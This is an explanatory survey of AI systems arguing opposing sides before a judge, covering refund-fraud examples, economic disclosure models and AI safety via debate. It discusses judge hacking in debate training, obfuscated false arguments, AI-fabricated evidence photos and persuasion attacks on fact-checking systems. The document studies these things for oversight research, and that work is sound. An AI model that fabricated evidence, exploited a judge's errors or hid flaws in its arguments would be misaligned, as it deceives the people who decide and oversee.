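# AI systems arguing and producing evidence on opposing sides: theory, experiments and the reliability of adjudication

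## What does it mean for AI systems to argue and produce evidence on opposing sides?

AI systems can write a legal claim, write the answer to it, produce a photograph of something that never happened and draft a decision between the parties. When systems argue and produce evidence for opposing sides, and a person or another system must decide who is right, they take part in an adversarial contest like a court case. Researchers study these contests using game theory, experiments with language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots), forensic examination of images and recordings, and the law of evidence.

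An *advocate* is a system or person whose task is to win the case for one side, whether or not that side is right. AI researchers usually call this a "debater". The *judge* is the human or model that decides between the sides. An *artifact* is an item that a side offers as evidence, such as a document, image, recording or message log, as distinct from an argument about it.

### A refund claim

Suppose a buyer orders a £30 ceramic vase from an online shop and asks for a refund within an hour of delivery, because the vase arrived in pieces. The buyer's AI assistant writes the claim, mentions that one corner of the parcel was crushed, and attaches a photograph of shards in an open box. The seller's AI replies with a picture of the vase in double packaging and points out that the buyer had tried to cancel the order the day before. The sales platform passes both submissions to a third system,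 which drafts a decision. An employee may or may not read the draft before the platform acts on it.

The case is invented, but its parts exist. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, describe platforms where chatbots handle refund requests and software approves some of them automatically, on the assumption that the buyer's photographs show the goods as they are. Media Drum World's *Shops face AI-faked photos of 'broken' goods in refund claims* (2026) reports that a British ceramics firm suspects, without proof, that a customer sent it an AI-made picture of a smashed mug. AI systems also draft documents in larger disputes. Sud.ua's *AI Wins a Court Case for the First Time* reports that Garfield AI, a British law firm built around a chatbot, prepared the papers for a £7,000 small claim that a human barrister then argued. In September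 2025, the American Arbitration Association launched a system that drafts awards in construction disputes for a human arbitrator to review and revise, according to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026).

The buyer's advocate can help its client in three ways. It can choose which true facts to show (selection), argue about what the facts mean (argument), and make false evidence (fabrication). Misinformation researchers draw similar distinctions. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), for example, lists cherry-picking, misrepresentation and fabrication as separate strategies. A single message can combine all three methods, but each poses a different problem for the judge.

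### Selection, argument and fabrication

*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) defines selection formally. Let *E* be the event that the advocate wants the judge to believe, *F* the set of all true facts, and *p* the level of belief that the advocate needs. The advocate looks for a subset *R* of *F* such that π(*E* | *R*) ≥ *p*, where π(*E* | *R*) is the probability that the judge gives to *E* after seeing only *R*.

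An example with made-up numbers shows how much room this leaves. The judge starts at even odds that the vase arrived broken and orders a refund whenever the probability is above one half. The example leaves out the photograph for now. Each remaining fact multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that fact is if the vase arrived broken than if it arrived whole.

| True fact | Who wants it shown | Factor |
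|---|---|---|
| The buyer complained within an hour | Buyer | 3 |
| One corner of the parcel was crushed | Buyer | 2 |
| The shop used double packaging | Seller | 1/4 |
| The buyer had tried to cancel the order | Seller | 1/3 |

If the facts bear on the matter independently, the buyer's two raise the odds to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86 per cent. The seller's two alone lower it to about 8 per cent. All four together give odds of 1 to 2, or 33 per cent. A judge who hears only the buyer therefore orders the refund, a judge who hears everything refuses it, and nobody has told a lie. (The calculation assumes a judge who takes the file at face value and never asks what is missing from it.)

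The judge here is missing evidence, which an opponent has every reason to supply. The judge could also look for it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that an AI judge confined to a fixed packet of material cannot collect a decisive item that the packet lacks, and discusses judges that use tools to gather evidence themselves. Both approaches can fail when only one side holds the evidence. If the only record of what happened is on the buyer's own doorbell camera, the seller and the judge may not know to ask for it.

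Two sides can argue even when no evidence is missing. *CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses real disputes from a shopping platform, where buyer and seller take turns submitting messages, images and videos, and a panel of volunteer jurors votes. In one example, the seller's video shows a vacuum cleaner charging normally before the sale, and the buyer's video, taken on receipt, shows a flashing light and a battery at 2 per cent. Both videos can be genuine. The parties disagree about whether the two together show a defect, and about which side should lose if that remains unclear.

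Economists have also modeled this kind of persuasion. In *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021), the persuader offers an interpretation of data the listener already has, without adding any new data. Listeners find an interpretation more compelling the better it explains those data. The buyer's quick complaint about the vase fits two stories equally well. The buyer may have opened the box and found shards, or may have regretted the purchase, failed to cancel it and looked for another way out.

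An advocate's skill matters when a judge has to choose between such stories. For legal disputes, Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, distinguish between winning by raising a point that the other side overlooked and winning by making the same point more convincingly. Only a new point gives the judge more information, which may well improve the decision. Win rates count both kinds of win the same way, so it is hard to tell from them alone whether advocacy is helping.

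Unlike selection and argument, fabrication breaks the link between the evidence in the file and real events. The shards in the photograph may never have existed. The buyer's side might also forge a chat in which the seller agrees to pay. A judge can then reason without a single mistake and still be wrong. An opponent is also of limited help. The seller was not there when the buyer opened the box, so the seller's advocate can say that the photograph looks odd but has no contrary fact to offer.

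The judge needs a check from outside the exchange. The shop can ask for the pieces back. A *detector*, meaning a person or system that classifies artifacts as authentic or AI-generated, can examine the picture. The file may also carry a *provenance record*, signed or embedded information about its origin and alterations. Knowing for certain whether the picture is authentic would not always settle the claim, because a buyer who dropped the vase after delivery could send a real photograph of the pieces with a false story. Fabrication also harms honest buyers, because the judge is now more suspicious of their photographs.

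The design of an AI contest can prevent some of these moves and allow others. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) presents *LexGuard*, a system that gives two AI advocates the same written account of a legal case. The prosecutor agent looks for facts that support liability, the defence agent looks for missing elements, exceptions and alternative readings, and each must tie every fact to a passage in the account. The agents still have plenty of room to select facts and argue from them, but much less room to invent them. This requirement offers no protection if the account itself is false.

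### One persuader or two

Most people who use AI ask one model a question, get an answer with reasons, and decide whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that this has the structure of *consultancy*, an experimental baseline in which one advocate, who may have the wrong answer to defend, argues alone before a judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of consultancy in which the judge can question the advocate between its statements. A platform that decides the vase claim after reading only the buyer's file is using something close to consultancy.

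In a *debate*, two advocates argue for opposite answers before the judge, over a number of turns fixed in advance. If exactly one answer is right, one of them always argues for it, whereas nobody does in a consultancy where the only advocate is arguing for the wrong answer. That difference alone may explain part of any advantage debate shows over consultancy, so it also matters how well the judge would have done without advocates.

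Legal ethics has long made an advocate's duties depend on whether an opponent is present. A lawyer ordinarily has to present only one side, because the other party will present the rest. When the other party is absent, as in an application for an emergency order, the lawyer must tell the court the material facts even if they hurt the client. The North Carolina State Bar's *98 Formal Ethics Opinion 1* sets out this rule and quotes the reason for it, that such a hearing has "no balance of presentation by opposing advocates".

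Adding a second persuader also changes the judge's task. A judge who hears only one can be misled by simply going along, but a judge who hears two on opposing sides has to compare them, which takes more ability. The judge can also draw inferences from silence. If the seller could easily have produced the packing picture and did not, the judge may wonder why, although a shop may also stay silent because answering would cost more than the vase. Suttle and Lillis call the setting with two advocates trilateral and the setting with one persuader bilateral. They argue that a legal decision-maker in the trilateral setting has to avoid two opposite faults: being unmoved by any argument, which makes the hearing pointless, and always siding with the more skilful speaker, which means deciding the wrong question.

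*Persuadability*, in this sense, is how far the decision depends on who argued each side when the merits stay the same. One could test it by having the buyer's and seller's AI systems swap sides and seeing whether the same side still wins or the same AI system does. However, a judge too weak to follow either argument, who in effect decides at random, will also look independent of the advocates, a limitation Suttle and Lillis acknowledge in their own measure.

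Two more terms come from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. In a *zero-sum game*, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, as in a debate with one winner and one loser. The refund dispute is only roughly zero-sum, because the £30 must end up with one party or the other but a long quarrel hurts both. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy.

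Stability of that kind does not guarantee a good outcome. Suppose that contesting a claim costs the shop more than £30, that the platform saves money by approving small claims unread, and that false claims carry no penalty. A dishonest buyer then does best by sending a fabricated picture, the shop by not replying, and the platform by approving the claim unread. None of them can do better by changing only their own behaviour, and every such claim is wrongly decided. Much of the theory is a search for rules under which the equilibrium rewards honesty. This includes the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues that introduced debate as a way to supervise AI.

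### Where these contests occur

That proposal belongs to the first of three settings, the training and checking of AI systems. The problem there is how people can supervise systems more capable than they are, which is called *scalable oversight*. Two models argue over an answer, a human or a weaker model judges, and developers can use the verdicts as a training signal. Because training rewards whatever wins, it can also reward *judge hacking*, which is winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

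Legal and commercial disputes are another setting, which includes the vase example, small claims, arbitration and the work of disputes teams at large platforms. Automated fact-checking is a less obvious one. A fact-checking system compares a claim with evidence and labels it true or false, and anyone who words a claim so that it will pass is acting as an advocate. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) covers rewordings that add no new factual claim and only shift emphasis or framing. The opposing side may be only the evidence in the system's files, with no advocate to explain it.

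The settings differ in ways that limit how far findings from one apply to another. In oversight experiments, the two debaters are often copies of the same model, and the experimenter knows the right answer. The buyer and seller may have systems of very unequal quality. Each holds evidence the other has never seen and can forge evidence, and perhaps no one will ever establish what was in the box.

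Not every conversation between AI systems is a contest of this sort. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies AI agents that bargain for consumers and merchants. The agents have opposed interests but no judge, and the outcome is whatever they agree to. Cooperative discussion may have a judge but has no side to win. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes it from debate. In the paper's definition of debate, each participant must keep its initial answer to the end, so the judge always faces a disagreement. In the cooperative alternative, both participants aim at the correct answer, look for the premise or step on which they really differ, and may adopt the other's view at any turn. They can then give the judge a consensus, though it may be wrong.

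That alternative assumes, as Jiang and colleagues state openly, that the participants generally reason in good faith. This can't be assumed of a buyer's advocate with £30 to win, or of a model rewarded in training for winning. Someone then has to decide between the sides, and the question is when their opposition makes that decision more accurate and when it only rewards the better advocate or forger. The seller's AI improves the decision on the vase if it reveals the attempted cancellation, or shows that a crushed corner proves little about what was inside two boxes. The decision becomes no more accurate if the shop wins because it pays for a more fluent system, or if the case depends on a photograph that neither side can prove real or fake.

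## When does competition between interested parties bring out the truth?

Lawyers in England and the United States have long assumed that a judge learns most when two opposing parties make their own cases. In this *adversarial* procedure, the parties find and present the evidence. In the *inquisitorial* procedure of continental Europe, the judge directs the search. Since the 1980s, economists have built mathematical models of both to work out when rivalry between the parties informs the decision and when it only adds expense. Most of these models predate AI advocates, but their conclusions depend on who holds the evidence, what it costs to produce and whether anyone can forge it, and AI systems affect all three.

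Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional view that competition among interested parties brings out everything relevant. They assumed *verifiable evidence*, which a party can withhold but cannot forge. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) expresses their definition in symbols. Let Θ be the set of possible states of the world and θ the true one. A party can send a message *m*, which is a subset of Θ, only if *m* contains θ. A shop whose packaging scored 2 out of 5 in a drop test can therefore tell the judge "2" or "3 or lower". It can also say "from 1 to 5", which reveals nothing about the score, but it cannot say "4".

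### What a judge can infer from silence

A single interested party may be enough to bring out the truth. Suppose the shop in the refund dispute holds such a score, all five scores are equally likely, and the judge treats the shop better the higher the judge thinks its score is. If shops always kept quiet, the judge would expect a 3, the average, so a shop with a 4 or a 5 would do better by showing its score. The shops that stay silent would then have a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so a shop with a 3 would also do better by showing its score. That lowers the average among silent shops to 1.5, so a shop with a 2 shows its score as well. Only a shop with a 1 has nothing to gain, and the judge can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process *unravelling*. Grossman and Milgrom published early versions in separate papers in 1981.

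No opponent took part, but the judge had to reason carefully. Milgrom and Roberts's result requires a judge who is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the party's preferences. To hold a missing score against the shop, the judge must know that the drop test exists and that a high score helps the shop. People often fall short of this standard in laboratory versions of the game. Unravelling stops partway because receivers overestimate the results that senders withhold, and because senders with middling results don't disclose them even when they would benefit from doing so.

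Milgrom and Roberts find that competition does not in general make up for a judge's weaknesses, but that it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Let *y*\* be the decision that the judge would reach with all the facts, and suppose that a judge who takes the file at face value is about to decide something else. If the parties want opposite things, one of them prefers *y*\* to that decision. That party has all the facts, so it can obtain *y*\* by putting them in the file. The wrong decision is therefore not an equilibrium, even though the judge has inferred nothing from anyone's silence. In the refund dispute, the party that prefers *y*\* is the shop, which gains by adding the two facts that the buyer left out.

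This argument assumes that nobody can forge evidence, that the parties hold the relevant facts, and that some party gains from each disclosure the judge needs. In ordinary disputes, at least one of these assumptions is often false. For example, the shop cannot supply footage that only the buyer's doorbell camera recorded. If buyer and seller agreed on a false price to avoid tax, neither gains by telling the judge the real price, even if the refund depends on it. The argument also assumes that the judge can take in everything the parties show, which designers of AI debate protocols cannot assume.

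Disclosing evidence must also take little effort or money. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when verifiable information takes effort or money to disclose, one sender's disclosures can substitute for another's. Each sender discloses less because it expects the other's evidence to partly inform the judge, and adding a sender can leave the judge worse off. They do not find this harm when the effort or money goes into concealing or falsifying information instead. AI may well make disclosure easier. A shopkeeper might not spend twenty minutes looking for a packing photograph to defend £30, but an AI assistant can search the shop's files in seconds.

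### The burden of proof

Parties sometimes stay silent because they have no evidence. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an adversarial procedure, in which two opposed parties make their cases, with an inquisitorial one, in which the arbitrator investigates alone. Shin finds the adversarial procedure strictly superior, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. Its advantage comes from the burden of proof, which determines who loses when neither party proves anything.

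In a simplified example with invented numbers, the vase is equally likely to have arrived broken or whole. The buyer, who owns the camera, obtains proof of what happened 90 per cent of the time, and the shop does so 30 per cent of the time. Each side shows its proof only if the proof helps its case. The judge therefore receives no proof in 10 per cent of cases where the vase arrived broken and 70 per cent of cases where it arrived whole. When the judge receives none, the vase is seven times as likely to have arrived whole as broken, so the judge should refuse the refund. Refusing is wrong only when the vase arrived broken and the buyer has no proof, which happens in 5 per cent of all disputes.

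If an investigator does the job instead and finds proof 60 per cent of the time, the average of the two parties' rates, the investigator can only guess in the remaining 40 per cent of disputes and so gets 20 per cent of all disputes wrong. A well-equipped buyer's failure to produce proof is evidence about the vase, but an investigator's failure to find any is not. In a case this simple, the advantage of using opposing parties disappears if both are equally likely to have proof. Shin also finds increasing returns to improving an interested party's information, but not to improving the investigator's.

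The judge must know which party is likely to have proof. A judge who wrongly puts the burden of proof on the shop in the example will get 35 per cent of disputes wrong, far more than the investigator does. AI makes this mistake easier to make, because the parties' record-keeping can change quickly. A small shop that kept no records last year may now run software that photographs and logs every parcel.

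People may not reason about the burden of proof in this way. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures in the laboratory. When the proceedings had failed to bring out the decisive facts, decision makers did not draw the inferences in Shin's theory. Those in the adversarial procedure were more likely than those in the inquisitorial one to divide the disputed amount equally. Splitting the £30 in the example equally would give £15 to a buyer who is seven times as likely to be wrong as right, and would make a claim with no evidence worth £15.

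The shop's advocate could question the buyer about what the camera recorded. Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model such questioning as a test that one party uses to persuade the court that the other withheld something relevant. They find that, without appropriate safeguards, cross-examination lowers the quality of the court's decision and changes which kind of error the court is likely to make. A judge therefore cannot assume that more questioning by opponents makes a party's silence more informative.

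### Who searches, and what they look for

Someone also has to find the evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask what it costs to motivate people to search when their pay can depend on the final decision but not directly on their effort. Suppose that a side wins if evidence is found only for that side, and that evidence for both sides or neither leads to a default, such as a half refund. Each search for one side's evidence costs £1 and has a 40 per cent chance of finding it.

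If a single investigator earns a fee whenever the decision departs from the default, searching for one side's evidence gives a 40 per cent chance of payment. Searching for both sides' evidence raises the chance only to 48 per cent, because finding evidence for both sides leads back to the default. The second search adds 8 percentage points, so if each search costs £1, the fee must be at least £12.50 to make the second one worthwhile. The investigator then receives £6 on average for £2 of work. If two advocates search instead, each paid only for winning outright, each has a 24 per cent chance of payment. A fee of about £4.17 is enough for each, and together they receive only £2 on average. If each search finds evidence more than half the time, no fee of this kind will induce a single investigator to search for both sides' evidence.

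Advocates are cheaper than a neutral investigator here because neither advocate loses by finding evidence that cancels out their own earlier work. However, each has an incentive to hide any evidence they find for the other side. As searching gets cheaper, the saving also shrinks in proportion. If an AI system can search both sides' records for a few pence, overpaying a neutral investigator matters much less, and this argument for advocates is much weaker.

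Advocates do not present a fair sample of the evidence. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares an adversarial decision based on each party's most favourable piece of evidence with an inquisitorial decision based on the average of all the evidence, and finds that neither regime dominates. This is probably because their accuracy depends on how the evidence is distributed. If ten pieces of evidence are drawn evenly from a range centred on the truth, the midpoint between the two extremes has less than half the variance of the average. A few outliers can reverse this, because the extremes are then the least reliable evidence.

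The problem is worse when one party searches more than the other. Suppose pieces of evidence are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true value is 0.5. If each party examines five pieces and submits the one that most favours its side, the midpoint of the two submissions is right on average. If the party arguing for a high value has an AI that examines a hundred pieces while the other party still examines five, the midpoint rises to about 0.58 on average. Both submissions are genuine, and a judge who saw only those two would have no obvious sign of the imbalance.

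In *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017), the parties do not know the truth in advance. They choose what information to produce, as a company does when it decides which trials of a drug to run. Slides for the paper mention media-ownership regulation, free-speech law and adversarial courts as areas where people have traditionally trusted competition to increase information. Gentzkow and Kamenica find that the effect of competition on information is ambiguous in general. They identify a necessary and sufficient condition for the competitive outcome to be at least as informative as the one the parties would choose together, whatever the parties want. Informally, each party must be able to move to any more informative outcome on its own, whatever the others have revealed.

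The condition can fail when, for example, the seller has an encrypted message log and the buyer has the key. Neither can inform the judge by submitting its own part alone, so it is an equilibrium for both to submit nothing, even if both would prefer the judge to read the log. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) show that more competition tends to increase the information revealed if every party can choose any kind of signal, including one correlated with the others' signals. A dispute in which each side controls its own devices and accounts will usually resemble the encrypted log more than this model.

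### When parties can distort the evidence

In the models so far, the parties could hide evidence but not alter it. *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) lets them alter it at a cost. The judge has to set a number, such as the damages that B owes A. A wants a high number and B a low one, and both know the true value, *x*. Presenting a case for the figure *x*ᵢ costs *c* + 0.5(*x*ᵢ − *x*)², where *c* is the fixed cost of making a submission. Small distortions add little to the cost and large ones add a lot, partly because expert witnesses charge more the further they stray from the truth.

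If only A testifies, A overstates the true value by 1. The judge expects this, subtracts 1 and sets the right figure. A cannot gain by being honest, because the judge would still subtract 1. Each extra unit of exaggeration raises the award by one unit and adds *x*ᴀ − *x* to A's costs, so A exaggerates until *x*ᴀ − *x* equals 1. If both parties testify, the judge averages their figures. An extra unit of exaggeration then moves the award by only half a unit, so each party distorts by 0.5. If true damages are 10, a lone claimant would submit 11, while two opposed parties would submit 10.5 and 9.5.

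The award is accurate whether the judge hears one party or both, but the total cost differs. Hearing one party costs *c* + 0.5, while hearing both costs 2*c* + 0.25. Hearing both therefore costs less when the fixed cost *c* is below 0.25, because the reduction in distortion outweighs the duplicated effort. The judge should rule without any evidence if even the less costly option costs more than perfect information is worth. That value is *h*σ², where σ² is the variance of the judge's initial beliefs about *x* and *h* is the weight the judge puts on errors. Hearing both parties is thus worthwhile if *c* is at most 0.25 and *h*σ² is at least 2*c* + 0.25. If *c* is above 0.25, the judge should hear one party, provided *h*σ² is at least *c* + 0.5.

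Emons and Fluet also consider a judge who commits in advance to reading the reports only with probability *a*. Two parties then distort by 0.5*a* each, since their exaggeration may have no effect, but the judge has to rely on an estimate whenever the reports go unread. Letting the parties testify in turn can eliminate distortion altogether, because A tells the truth if B would answer any exaggeration with one of its own. However, the earlier pattern of mutual distortion is still an equilibrium, and Emons and Fluet admit that it is unclear why the parties would settle on the honest one.

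In this model, both parties must testify when the judge calls on them. In Emons and Fluet's *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, they can decline, and in equilibrium they never both testify. A procedure that only invites both sides to submit evidence may therefore lose the restraint that comes from hearing both.

The model can be extended to cover cheaper distortion by setting the distortion part of the cost to 0.5*k*(*x*ᵢ − *x*)², where a smaller *k* means cheaper distortion. By the same reasoning as before, a lone party exaggerates by 1/*k* and spends 1/(2*k*) on distortion. If *k* falls to a tenth of its value, both rise tenfold. The judge can still subtract the exaggeration and reach the right figure if *k* is above zero and the judge knows its value.

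Suppose instead that A acquires an AI system that lowers its *k* from 1 to 0.1, and the judge does not notice. If A testifies alone, it exaggerates by 10, the judge subtracts 1, and the award is too high by 9. If B, whose *k* is still 1, also testifies, A exaggerates by 5, B understates by 0.5, and the average is too high by 2.25. The two figures are also 5.5 apart instead of the usual 1, so the judge can see that something has changed. Emons and Fluet conjecture that uncertainty about the parties' ability to falsify evidence would strengthen the case for hearing both. This example supports their conjecture, although the award is still too high when both testify.

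Evidence can be useful even if it can be forged. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* studies evidence whose production cost depends on how a party behaved. Requiring evidence that costs less to produce after good behaviour rewards that behaviour, and Sanchirico argues that unforgeable evidence, even when available, is unlikely to be the best choice for the system. A photograph of a broken vase used to have this property to some extent. A buyer whose vase arrived in pieces could take one for nothing, but a dishonest buyer had to smash a vase first. An image generator removes most of that difference. Dishonest buyers then choose how often to forge and judges choose how often to check, which is itself an inspection game.

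### Winning by volume

More pessimistic work treats litigation as a contest of effort. The economist Gordon Tullock saw opposing litigants as *rent-seekers*, people who spend resources to win a larger share of existing wealth without creating more. Zywicki, in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*, reviews this argument and judges it stronger, in theory and on the evidence, than Tullock's attack on judge-made law. Parisi (2002), in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, uses the same approach to compare adversarial and inquisitorial systems.

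Suppose two sides dispute a sum *V* and file *x*₁ and *x*₂ documents, where each document costs *c*. Side 1 wins with probability *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂), so its expected gain is *Vx*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *cx*₁. It files documents until one more would add only *c* to its expected winnings, which happens when *Vx*₂/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = *c*. Side 2 faces the same calculation, so both file the same number *x*, and the condition becomes *V*/(4*x*) = *c*. Each side therefore files *V*/(4*c*) documents and spends *V*/4.

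If £1,000 is at stake and each document costs £50, each side files 5. If AI lowers the cost to £0.50, each side files 500. Each side still spends £250 and has an even chance of winning, so neither gains from the technology, but the judge now has 1,000 documents to read instead of 10. At two minutes each, that takes more than 33 hours instead of 20 minutes.

Unequal access to AI changes the result much more. If each document costs side 1 *c*₁ and side 2 *c*₂ to produce, side 1 wins with probability *c*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂).

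| Cost per document, side 1 / side 2 | Documents filed | Spending per side | Side 1 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 / £50 | 5 / 5 | £250 | 50% |
| £0.50 / £0.50 | 500 / 500 | £250 | 50% |
| £10 / £50 | 13.9 / 2.8 | £139 | 83% |
| £0.50 / £50 | 19.6 / 0.2 | £10 | 99% |

Total spending falls as the inequality grows, because the weaker side gives up. A platform that saw only its customers' legal bills falling could mistake this for an improvement. Limiting filings works well in this model. If the judge accepts no more than five documents from each side, both sides file five, even in the last case, and the chances return to 50 per cent. But the side without AI still pays £250 for its documents, while its opponent pays £2.50.

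The formula omits the merits of the case, but one can add them by weighting each side's documents. If the side that is right has documents three times as persuasive as its opponent's, and costs are equal, it wins 75 per cent of the time, however cheap documents become. If that side still pays £50 per document while its opponent pays £10, its chance of winning falls to 37.5 per cent. In this version, cheaper advocacy does not reduce accuracy as long as costs fall equally for both sides.

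The judge in the contest also learns nothing about the parties' incentives. Emons and Fluet object that such models fix the link between effort and outcome in advance, whereas the judge in their own model understands why the parties exaggerate. A judge who knows that another document costs 50 pence should give little weight to its mere existence. The contest also leaves out settlement, the judge's reading time, forged documents and the new disputes that people might start once claims are cheap to write. These omissions do not all bias the result in the same direction, so the figure of 500 filings illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

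*The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost, but that the inquisitorial procedure may still be better because the state controls all the spending on investigation. Under the adversarial procedure, individual wealth limits that spending, which can produce large inequalities. AI could reduce these inequalities if it is cheap enough to give poorer litigants an advocate they could not otherwise afford, or increase them if the best systems remain expensive.

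### Language models as senders

The economic models assume that parties keep damaging facts to themselves, but language models have not always managed this. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) tests them in the Chameleon Game, where every player except the "chameleon" knows a secret word. Each player gives a response word, and those who know the secret word try to identify the chameleon without revealing it. A chameleon who is caught can still win by guessing the secret word.

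The models that knew the secret word won less than 6 per cent of games, excluding matches between copies of Qwen3. They could have won 23 per cent by ignoring the word when choosing their responses. Instead, their responses revealed so much that the chameleon could easily work it out. An advocate with the same weakness might accidentally reveal what its client wanted to hide, which would help a judge. The disclosure models do not include this possibility.

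Relying on that would be unwise. A word game has no judge or legal file, and nobody had trained these models to win it. Their ability also varied. GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, was among the best at identifying the chameleon and blended in better than other models when it was the chameleon.

Other researchers are working on games closer to the economic theory. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) presents a benchmark for the honesty of language models whose preferences differ from those of the people they advise. *Verification Required* (2026) studies how the credibility of information affects AI persuasion. In one of its settings, checking is cheap but unreliable, and disclosing key verifiable facts costs more, so the sender has a stronger incentive to omit them. This setting removes two of the conditions for unravelling. The judge cannot fully trust the result of a check, and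 cannot treat an omission as proof of bad news, since the sender may have found disclosure too expensive.

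## Can the rules of a debate make honesty the winning strategy?

Economists mostly take the judge's procedure as given and ask how the parties will respond. AI researchers who study debate instead look for rules under which a system does best by telling the truth, so that training it to win also trains it to be honest.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the basic version in *AI safety via debate*. Each debater chooses its own answer, and after the exchange a human decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood, whereas the advocates' sides in the refund dispute are fixed from the start. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiment.

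### Narrowing a dispute to one entry

Suppose a shop's ledger lists eight refunds of £12, £30, £7, £25, £18, £40, £9 and £15, which add up to £156. Alice, the first debater, claims the total is £176. The judge has no time to add up the ledger, but the rules require Alice to state a total for each half. Bob, her opponent, picks the half whose total he disputes, and they repeat the process on that half until a single entry is left.

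| Claim in dispute | Alice's split | True values | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight entries: £176 | £74 + £102 | £74 + £82 | Entries 5 to 8 |
| Entries 5 to 8: £102 | £78 + £24 | £58 + £24 | Entries 5 and 6 |
| Entries 5 and 6: £78 | £38 + £40 | £18 + £40 | Entry 5 |

The judge opens the ledger at entry 5, finds £18 where Alice claimed £38, and rules for Bob. Alice could have spread the extra £20 over both halves, but at least one half would still have been false, because two true halves add up to the true total. If she had given the true total, she could have defended every half and every entry that Bob chose to challenge, so that is her best opening claim.

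Doubling the length of the ledger adds only one round. A ledger of about a million entries takes 20 rounds, and the judge still opens it only once. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether a single number is prime.

The method works only if Bob knows which half is false and the entries are genuine. If the million-entry ledger had one false entry and Bob guessed at every round, he would reach it about once in a million debates. Irving and colleagues point out that debate works only if the material the debaters reveal cannot itself be a lie, and that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin flip if the coin stays hidden. In the refund dispute, the method would narrow the argument to the photograph of the shards, which the judge would have no way to check.

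### The theorem and its assumptions

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory a computer needs grows with the length of the question. It calls a method efficient if this growth is *polynomial*, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an efficient algorithm, *H*, to see what debate could achieve in principle.

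Working alone, the judge *H* can answer only questions in the class P. With one advocate, it can also check solutions the advocate finds, which gives the class NP. With two advocates, Alice makes a statement *x* and Bob replies with *y*. Alice can win if there is some *x* for which *H* rules in her favour whatever Bob replies (∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1, where *q* is the question). Suppose the question is where to go on holiday and the judge can only compare two destinations at a time. Alice must name the best one, because Bob would beat any other choice by naming somewhere better.

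Each further turn adds another "some" or "every" to the formula. The theorem says that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in the class PSPACE, one can choose an efficient judge so that optimal play gives the right answer. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. The proof is short because theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written as such a formula, and the debaters' turns supply the terms. One example is finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. An amateur who could never find the best move can still check that the moves were legal and count the score after two perfect players have finished.

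The theorem assumes that *H* applies its test without error and that both debaters always find the best move, however much computation this takes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect trained systems to solve all of PSPACE. They also worry that training may not settle on honest play. Two honest debaters might gradually forget how to catch lies, and lying would then work again.

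### Flaws that nobody can find

The assumption of unlimited computation turned out to matter a great deal. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. The team had found rules against several dishonest tactics, such as evasion and shifting definitions, but had no remedy for what they called *obfuscated arguments*. These are long arguments for a false conclusion that contain only a few faulty steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither can find the fault.

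Factoring large numbers shows how a debater can make a false argument whose flaw the opponent cannot locate. Let *N* be the product of two very large primes that nobody has revealed. A quick test shows that *N* is not prime, but no known efficient method finds its factors. Alice claims that *N* is prime. She divides the possible factors into a lower and an upper half and says that neither half contains a factor of *N*. Bob knows that she is wrong about one of them, but if he could reliably say which, he could factor *N* by repeatedly halving the range. For a number 2,048 bits long, the search up to its square root takes about 1,024 halvings, and Bob's chance of guessing right every time is one in 2¹⁰²⁴. Alice can make her argument without knowing where the factor is either.

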